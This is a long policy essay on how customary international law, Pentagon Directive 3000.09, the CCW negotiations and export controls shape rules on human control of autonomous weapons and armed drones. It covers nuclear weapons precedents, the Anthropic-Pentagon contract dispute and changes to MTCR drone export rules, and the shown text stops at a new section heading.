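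Lawyers disagree on how many specially affected states must object to stop a customary rule from forming. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) treats these states' acceptance as necessary but not sufficient for a customary rule. It also discusses the view of Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, that several objecting states can prevent a custom but one alone does not necessarily have a veto.

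### Who counts as specially affected

The United States has applied the label "specially affected" mainly to states with powerful armed forces or long experience of war. A 2005 ICRC study of customary humanitarian law treated every state as having a legal interest in the rules of war. John Bellinger and William Haynes, the senior lawyers at the State and Defense Departments, replied in 2006 that the ICRC had given too much weight to states with little history of fighting. They reserved the label for states with a distinctive history of participating in armed conflict. The Pentagon took a similar position in its 2015 *Law of War Manual*.

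A serious argument for this position is that an army that fights often has had to find out which rules it can follow under fire, whereas a government that never fights can approve a demanding rule without having to follow it in battle. But the American version of the test measures how much a state takes part in war, and war also affects states on whose territory others fight. Heller argues that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states in the Global South significant power over custom. He points out that "occupying or occupied" states may qualify even under the Pentagon manual, though the manual does not explain how an occupied state could have the required history. On Heller's approach, states that have repeatedly suffered foreign drone strikes might block a new rule permitting such strikes, just as nuclear powers hope to block a rule against their weapons.

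Some governments already argue along these lines. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) describes how the African Union told the International Court of Justice that former colonies were specially affected by the law on decolonisation. Pakistan made a similar argument for vulnerable states in the court's proceedings on climate change. China told the International Law Commission that any state with concrete influence on a rule's formation should qualify, whatever its size. The United States objected when the Commission removed the doctrine of specially affected states from the draft. The Commission left the doctrine out of its formal conclusions and discussed it in the commentary, where it rejected the idea that "specially affected" refers to a state's relative power.

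Critics of the doctrine make two replies to Heller. The first is that war concerns every state, so none should receive extra weight, a view two dissenting judges took of nuclear weapons in 1996. The second is that a fairer definition might change little in practice. The British lawyer Michael Akehurst wrote in the 1970s that powerful states influence custom because they act more often and publicise their actions better, not because their practice is intrinsically more important. Even under a fairer definition, a judge looking for evidence would find hundreds of pages of American military doctrine and perhaps a single statement from a country under attack. Sulaiman supports a broader doctrine but accepts part of this criticism, and urges developing countries to write down more of their own laws and positions.

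Lashkevich proposes giving extra weight to states with sustained experience of the activity in question, if they explain their legal views openly and several of them agree. This removes the single-state veto, and requiring openness would disadvantage governments that keep their practice secret. The proposal is still likely to favour states whose armies operate abroad, because he defines experience by a state's operations rather than by what its population suffers.

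The court took no position on the African Union's theory in the climate case, and it has never fully explained the doctrine. Both the American version and Heller's are therefore arguments about what the law should be, although the American one has had more influence on military lawyers.

### Nuclear weapons

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban pointed out that no state had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that the Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use. In 1961, for example, it had declared their use contrary to the UN Charter, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions. The United States answered in a letter of June 1995 that no customary rule could form if the nuclear powers objected to it. Britain made the same argument about a wider group, which included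 states with nuclear weapons on their territory.

In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court found no complete ban on nuclear weapons in either custom or treaty. It held that using them would generally violate humanitarian law, but could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Because states disagreed deeply about why nobody had used the weapons, the court could not find that they felt legally bound not to. The Assembly's resolutions showed deep concern, but too many states had voted against them or abstained for the resolutions to establish that states accepted a legal ban. The court concluded that "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was hampering the emergence of a ban.

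The policy of the few states that have nuclear weapons, and of those that rely on an ally's, was enough to prevent a rule that most of the Assembly wanted. It is less clear whether the court accepted the American theory. Heller considers whether the passage on deterrence refers indirectly to specially affected states, but finds this reading unconvincing. The court may instead have thought that so much disagreement ruled out general acceptance, whichever states disagreed.

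In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States, Britain and France had boycotted the negotiations. On the day the treaty was adopted, they announced that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it reflected customary international law or contributed to the development of that law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018, and all five also denied that the treaty set any new standards or norms.

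The five were using both doctrines. They denied that the treaty could contribute to custom, to try to stop a general rule from forming, and they objected early and publicly so that they could claim an exemption if one formed anyway. Their statements probably mattered less than their arsenals, because even if they had stayed silent, a court could hardly have found a general practice of giving up nuclear weapons while the five were modernising theirs. The nuclear states have limited the treaty's legal reach, but its parties are still bound by everything it requires.

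### Could human control become a customary duty?

Nuclear weapons had existed for half a century when the court gave its opinion, but states are still deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon. Suppose lawyers proposed a rule that a state may use an autonomous weapon only if a human retains control over its use of force. To count as custom, the rule would have to be specific enough for a court to apply and reflect a general practice that states accept as law.

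It is already difficult to say what a customary rule on autonomous weapons would require. Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That definition helps to settle what the rule would cover, but the meaning of "control" is less settled. The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" from the CCW talks resembles the "special circumstances" of Article 6, because each leaves open the point on which states disagree. A customary rule could still form, since much of the law of war uses broad standards, but it might be too general to decide hard cases.

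Supporters of new law often cite General Assembly votes as evidence that states accept it. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly, meeting in plenary, then decides whether to adopt it. Adding the two vote totals, or comparing one year's committee vote with another year's plenary vote, is misleading.

The content of the resolutions has changed from year to year. In the 2023 text, states stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons' risks (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). That text led to a 2024 report by the Secretary-General, which drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). The 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York for all states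 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The 2025 text called on the CCW group to complete its elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The votes are listed below, with the later plenary totals taken from the UN records for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

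| Date | Stage | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 22 December 2023 | Plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2 December 2024 | Plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
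| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Included Israel, Russia and the United States |
| 1 December 2025 | Plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | Included Israel, Russia and the United States |

According to Computer Weekly, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in the 2023 committee vote. The United States voted in favour that year. In 2026, when the text called for negotiations, the committee voted 163 to 5 in favour, a result Stop Killer Robots reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in the totals mean little, because attendance varies. Ten fewer states took part in the 2023 plenary vote than in the committee vote seven weeks earlier.

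A resolution of this kind may be evidence that states accept a legal duty, but it does not create one. In 1996 the court held that the value of that evidence depends on the resolution's content and on the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it. A series of resolutions may also show acceptance developing over time. Nearly half of those voting did not support the 1961 nuclear resolution, which stated a legal rule. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have had overwhelming support, but none declares that a state already breaks the law by using such a weapon without human control. The 164 votes show wide agreement that the weapons raise serious problems and that states should work on rules for them.

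A call to negotiate a new treaty is only weak evidence that the law does not yet contain the rule, because states often write down rules they already accept to make them clearer. A vote for a resolution does not prove support for a binding treaty. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, well below the number that voted for any of the resolutions. Statements in which governments give their view of existing law, such as some of the submissions to the Secretary-General, would be better evidence that they accept the rule.

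State practice is harder to establish. Armies rarely disclose how much a weapon does without its operator, and video of a strike may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. Even if every army kept a person in charge, its reasons would matter. It might do so because its software makes mistakes or its commanders want to decide for themselves, not because it believes the law requires it. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to American forces, and a government can adopt such a rule as policy without accepting it as a legal obligation.

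States that develop or use these weapons would probably count as specially affected on any view of the doctrine. Sulaiman recounts that even the ICRC's study, which gave the doctrine a small role, cited states developing laser weapons as an example. Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel would therefore be a serious obstacle to a general rule. On Heller's approach, states where others use the weapons would also count, and their support might partly offset this opposition. Ukraine would qualify on both grounds, since it uses drones with growing autonomy and Russia uses them against it.

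If a duty of human control became custom, the three great powers would have unequal claims to exemption. Russia has voted against the resolutions every year. The United States changed its vote between 2023 and 2025, but it did not concede such a duty by voting for a text that asserted none, and in the CCW talks it has denied that human control and judgment are existing legal requirements. China would have the weakest claim, because the head of its delegation told the A Coruña summit that weapons should always remain under human control. He was not necessarily describing a legal duty, but China would find it hard to show that it had clearly and persistently objected to one.

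Customary law does not yet include a separate duty of human control, and present votes and practice would not create one soon. Austria and Pakistan instead argue that humanitarian law already requires human control, because without it an army cannot distinguish civilians from fighters or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Those basic rules already bind all three great powers, so neither doctrine would exempt them. The dispute would then be about what the existing rules require of someone using an autonomous weapon, and much of the written evidence is in the military directives of the states that have refused a new treaty.

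## How national military doctrine defines human control

The best known of these directives is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ash Carter issued it in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and it was the first American policy on the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have defended that phrase in Geneva against proposals to require human control.

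The directive binds only American forces, but it can affect an agreement if negotiators borrow its words, or if members copy it into their own doctrine or come to accept the conduct it allows as compliance.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an operator fires at one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

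The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development and again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

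At the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. The officials must also see a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and lawyers must have completed their review. A later change to the algorithms or targets requires new approval if it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved.

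Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people. The exemptions also cover jammers and other non-lethal systems used against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since added a provision on reporting such waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

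Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense cited an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed one, and noted that officials had since become more ambiguous. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to answer questions about specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The second objection is partly answered by the three officials' role, since they decide for each weapon that needs their approval. But they publish neither their decisions nor their reasons, so another government adopting the American standard could copy the procedure without knowing which weapons have passed it.

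### Whether the Pentagon changed the directive in 2026

In a Department of Defense news release, a Pentagon official called the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 "a clarification, not a major change". Events in 2026 may lead to a larger change. In March, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January memo on speeding up military AI had "apparently" removed the requirement of appropriate human judgment. Later documents suggest that the requirement survived. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego still described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy on autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026).

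Gallego feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An accident with an autonomous weapon could also lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, and Gallego warned in the letter that an adversary might cause one on purpose. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version was still the latest available.

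CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help the Pentagon keep up with the technology, but they also make the directive a less stable reference for other states. A government that adopts "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a treaty could find that the Pentagon has changed what it means by the phrase a year later.

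### Judgment and control

The main rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from the British campaign group Article 36 in 2013. The group wanted technology that behaves predictably, a user who has accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and a person who can intervene in time. Some governments have since taken the phrase to mean that a person must approve each attack, while others would accept a commander who understands the weapon and limits where and when it operates.

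American delegates have argued since 2016 that control is the wrong thing to require. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the software recommended a strike. An automatic system may also carry out a commander's intention better than a person steering by hand. These are good reasons not to treat control as sufficient, but they do not show that an army can do without it, since an operator who correctly judges that a strike should stop also needs a way to stop it.

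The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the text, states "should" ensure this judgement and control through a non-exhaustive list of measures. The table compares these measures with the closest American rules.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Directive 3000.09 |
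|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon act with appropriate care and follow the law of war |
| Scale | Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Time, area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions |
| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly modify mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Testing for unexpected behaviour, and new approval for substantial changes to the weapon |
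| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises the weapon | Clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions |
| Place and targets | A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | No general ban on targeting people, but autonomous weapons that do so need senior review |

The two documents overlap a good deal, and an army with a strict testing programme could probably satisfy most of both. They differ most on scale. The directive requires the weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, which could in principle be very wide, whereas under the rolling text the state should restrict the operation so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects. A commander who sent weapons to search a whole province for a week might satisfy the directive but would find it much harder to satisfy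 the rolling text.

At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles had already called for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Adding "good faith" shifts attention to whether the person was sincere, and an operator might sincerely trust a faulty recommendation. International criminal courts have used a stricter test, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position would have expected. The word "care" might bring back some of that strictness.

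Many delegations rejected the new phrase as too weak to protect civilians, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Some opponents of "human control" argued that the term does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the group should instead ask whether a safeguard meets present-day problems.

The American phrase had not replaced the older one when the group met for its last session. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, paragraph 36 of the draft then under discussion still recognised the need for human control and judgment. It also listed the chain of command, the limits on scale, human authority over changes to the mission, and deactivation. The organisation asked the drafters to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise,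 a state might argue that software could supply the control as long as a person supplied the judgment. The group adopted its report three days after the statement, following the late American and Russian changes. The report kept provisions on human responsibility and on limits of time and area.

### What China and Russia mean by an autonomous weapon

China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper to the expert group lists five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and can learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. The paper also describes acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control. People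 must be able to suspend them at any time, and armies must follow humanitarian law when using them.

China's working paper appears to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal, and a commander has little use for one that might attack friendly troops. A narrow ban may be easier for rival militaries to accept, and China's conditions for acceptable weapons could be demanding if they became binding rules. The paper doesn't say how to treat a weapon that fits neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable category.

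Russia has argued in its working papers, including those of 2019 and 2022, that existing humanitarian law needs no adaptation for autonomous weapons. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system, "other than ordnance", that carries out its missions without any involvement by an operator. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to choose the form of that control, and it dismisses "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law. Yet the control methods Russia lists include limiting a weapon's targets, operating time, area and scale, and being able to deactivate it. These are close to the measures in the rolling text. Russia mainly objects to making them international requirements, which other states could then accuse it of breaking.

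### One weapon under six standards

Suppose a commander launches ten explosive drones to search 100 square kilometres of farmland for up to two hours. Each drone uses software to look for one model of enemy tank and dives at the first one it recognises, without a human approving the strike. An operator can call the drones off by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the drones keep searching, and any that haven't found a tank after two hours destroy themselves. Their software does not learn during the flight.

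| Standard | How it classifies the drones | Whether the army may use them |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, because a tank model is not a specific target group | Yes, if senior officials approve them at both stages or the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
| "Meaningful human control" | Usually autonomous, though definitions vary | No, if a person must approve each strike; perhaps, if limits on time and area are enough |
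| Rolling text | Autonomous, even though a person set the target type | Yes, if the commander can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | A standard of conduct only, with no definition of the weapon | Yes, if the commander judged the attack honestly and carefully |
| China's 2022 paper | Not unacceptable, because they distinguish between targets and do not learn | Unclear, because people cannot suspend them while the enemy is jamming the signal |
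| Russia's papers | Possibly not autonomous weapons at all, if drones that explode on impact count as ordnance | Yes, under existing law and with whatever form of control the state chooses |

If the drones were used in a town full of civilian traffic, the rolling text might prohibit the attack, because the commander could no longer anticipate their effects. The Chinese classification would stay the same because it describes only the machine, although China also accepts that humanitarian law governs each attack. If the army removed the radio link, the timer might still satisfy the rolling text's provision on deactivation. Under China's definition, the drones would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

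All six standards would allow the attack on farmland in some circumstances. They differ in who decides whether those circumstances exist and in what the army would have to show afterwards.

### Influence and resemblance

The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The rolling text describes one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The drafters may have started from the American definition, which had been public for more than a decade. But the ICRC used a similar one, and such wording was common by 2025, so the similarity does not prove that a great power steered the text.

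The rolling text's limits on targets, duration, area and scale have an obvious source outside Washington, since the ICRC recommended all four in 2021. The terms for mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise a weapon resemble those in the 1996 CCW protocol on mines. The measures on stopping a weapon and on machine learning resemble two of China's five characteristics, but China uses them to narrow a ban, whereas the rolling text treats each as a separate safeguard. The resemblance does not show that the drafters took them from China.

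The passage on accountability offers better evidence of American drafting. The rolling text repeats, almost word for word, a 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States helped draft the eleven guiding principles that include this one. It was one of several governments that did so, and the group adopted the principles by consensus.

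NATO offers the strongest evidence that the Pentagon's doctrine influences other states' doctrine. The alliance's AI principles of October 2021, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares with other countries' standards, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Pentagon had adopted the same words twenty months earlier, and the United States is a leading member of NATO, so the alliance probably did not arrive at them independently. Belgium, one of the seven countries that proposed negotiating a protocol in November, therefore belongs to an alliance whose standard uses the Pentagon's language.

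The Cove quotes a British policy of "meaningful human control" achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". This wording is closer to the rolling text than to Directive 3000.09, and it includes a term that Washington rejects. The Lieber Institute article argues that the American position shapes allied doctrine and rules of engagement. That is plausible for NATO's principles, but the British case shows that even a very close ally can choose different wording.

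Russia's influence is easier to document, and it comes more from removing language than from defining terms. Russian and American opposition helped keep a commitment to negotiate a treaty out of the November mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How wartime use gives the words content

The United States argues for flexible wording because weapons vary. A ship's defences may have seconds to shoot down a missile, whereas a drone circling over a city may leave its operator several minutes to look again. A treaty that required the same human action in both cases would either leave the ship exposed or require too little of the drone operator. American delegates add that humanitarian law already requires human judgment on whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. They also warn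 that a fixed rule would handicap armies that obey it against enemies that do not. On this view, flexible wording keeps responsibility with commanders, who cannot excuse a bad attack by saying that someone completed the required step.

The Lieber Institute article, though fairly sympathetic to the American position, uses the war in Gaza to argue that a flexible standard can become nominal approval when an army is under pressure. Israel's Lavender system, which identified suspected members of armed groups, reportedly produced tens of thousands of potential targets after October 2023. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, and about one identification in ten was wrong. These accounts come mainly from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2024. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking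 intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

On paper, twenty seconds of reflexive approval would fail the American standard too, since it is almost exactly the example American delegates have used to argue against the word "control". But Lavender only recommended people as targets. Officers approved them, and pilots carried out the strikes. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and the rolling text covers only a combination of weapons and technology that can engage a target on its own. A hurried human approval could therefore keep the whole process outside both documents.

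CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the Pentagon's existing categories, but finds that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The CSIS proposal would cover more of the software that armies use. It would also cover many ordinary intelligence tools, and the great powers would probably resist that in any treaty.

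American wartime practice is harder to interpret. Varella reports that the US military used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, in its war on Iran, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was also used in the operation to seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither report establishes that the model chose a target. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon could answer part of this criticism by publishing how long its operators usually have to review a recommendation and how often they reject one.

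In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Directive 3000.09 treats this as terminal guidance, and the drone as semi-autonomous, if the pilot has already picked the vehicle. If the software picks one vehicle from several, the drone counts as autonomous, though the two strikes may look identical from the ground.

Wartime practice can change what an agreement means when its members adopt that practice or stop objecting to it. Suppose several parties to a future treaty bought targeting software and gave their officers twenty seconds for each decision. If the other parties accepted this as "context-appropriate", the phrase would come to permit it, even if the negotiators had intended otherwise. An outside state's practice has no such formal role in interpreting the treaty, and whether it could contribute to customary international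 law is a separate question, but its army may well be the first to show that quick approval is workable.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Procurement contracts also help define human control, because they determine what a supplier's software may do. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

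Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military uses a lawful product. The June memorandum later made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces depend on, and generally to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

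Each side has a reasonable point. A company answers to its owners and customers, not to voters, and an army cannot safely rely on software that a supplier might withdraw during a war. But a supplier may know its model's failures better than the buyer, and a contract is one of its few ways to insist on limits. Jessica Dorsey and four other academics, whom Varella cites, argue that companies cannot be the last defence against unreasonable government demands, and that the legal standard for using AI in war should be much higher.

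Hours after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract reportedly bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause may protect less than it seems to, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and American diplomats deny that existing law requires human control. If the Pentagon read the contract as strictly as those diplomats read the drafts in Geneva, it could argue that no such requirement exists. A court might instead treat the directive's rules on supervision and deactivation as a form of control.

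Courts have split over the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic and a parallel designation under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

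The appeals ruling concerned the security of suppliers, not the meaning of appropriate human judgment, but in practice it weakens one outside check on that meaning, because a company that insists on its own limits now risks losing military business. The remaining limits are the law and a directive that the Pentagon must review every year. A defence bill in Congress would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into American law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would not define the phrase. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the phrase, but it would still decide what it requires for each weapon.

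## How export policy spreads or undercuts rules

Anthropic struggled to keep limits on a product its own government was buying, but governments have more power over foreign buyers. A state that makes something other countries need can require export licences with conditions for each sale abroad, whether or not it belongs to any agreement on the subject.

When an exporter sells with conditions, its customers may follow rules that no treaty requires. They will comply only while they still need something from the exporter, such as spare parts or the next model, and while the exporter can check what they do. An exporter that refuses to sell can keep a product out of a country, which may support an agreement the exporter has never joined. The refusal stops working once another supplier offers a good enough substitute. A state outside an agreement can also sell what the members have promised to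 withhold. The product then spreads anyway, the members lose the sales, and some of them will want to relax the promise.

### Drones and the missile regime

All of this happened in the market for armed drones. In 1987 the United States and six other governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its 35 members apply common guidelines through their own export laws, not under a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Category I covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members accept a "strong presumption to deny" their export, with rare exceptions. Category II includes drones that can fly as far with a smaller payload, and members have more freedom to sell them.

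These figures suit missiles better than modern drones. Horowitz (2017) pointed out that early drones were mostly missile-test targets or short-range surveillance craft, while current ones return to base like aircraft. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms, which puts it in Category I. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, and the published weapons load of China's Wing Loong II is 480 kilograms, just under the threshold.

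China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, but according to press and expert reports, it has exported Category I drones. Michael Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz recounted in Good Authority that the Obama administration refused requests from Jordan, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates for armed or advanced drones, and all three then bought armed drones from China. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States exported to only one country.

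From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the guidelines, but members decide by consensus and the others did not agree. In July 2020 it announced on its own that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in Category II. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, made the State Department's case that this was consistent with the guidelines, because a presumption can be overcome and each government keeps the final decision. The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, describes this change as unilateral.

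The wording of the guidelines stayed the same, but the United States changed how it applied them to some drones. The examples below all have a range of more than 300 kilometres.

| Drone | Usual reading before 2020 | US reading from July 2020 | US reading from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries 150 kg at up to 220 km/h | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| Carries 1,700 kg at up to 480 km/h, like the Reaper | Strong presumption against sale | Case by case | Case by case |
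| Carries 600 kg at up to 900 km/h | Strong presumption against sale | Strong presumption against sale | Case by case |

### How far Chinese sales caused the change

American officials cited foreign competition both times. In July 2020 the White House complained that the old standards gave an "unfair advantage to countries outside of the MTCR". In 2025 an unnamed official said the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The figures for 2011 to 2019 make this explanation plausible, but a government that wants to sell more weapons would have reason to cite competition anyway.

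The later figures fit this account less well. According to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, an American think tank, Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014 and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. From 2018 to September 2023, Turkey made 65% of the three countries' 69 armed drone sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkey has belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997, but its TB2 drone is so far below the payload threshold that the guidelines leave Turkey fairly free to sell it. By 2025, therefore, the main competitor was a member of the regime selling a product that the rules allowed.

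There were also domestic reasons for the change. The 2020 decision followed years of lobbying by large American weapons makers, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020). The guidelines seem not to have been the main obstacle to American sales, since CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the decision. In March 2025, six months before the second change, the State Department approved the sale of MQ-9B drones to Qatar for an estimated $1.96 billion, according to DSCA's *Major Arms Sales*. Another obstacle, according to the Washington Institute, is American officials' fear that an adversary could obtain and study the technology.

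The 2025 change may still matter. Reuters (2025) reported that it would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, but the CNAS figures end too early to test this. Chinese sales probably explain why Washington sought a change in 2017 better than they explain why it went further in 2025.

Buyers of American drones need US permission to transfer them or to arm unarmed ones, and buyers of Category I drones must also hold periodic consultations about their use. Ford argued that freer American exports would spread these standards by taking customers from sellers with looser conditions. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. The White House invited the other members to adopt its 2020 interpretation, and if they do, Chinese sales will have helped to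 loosen a regime that China never joined.

### A nuclear exemption for India

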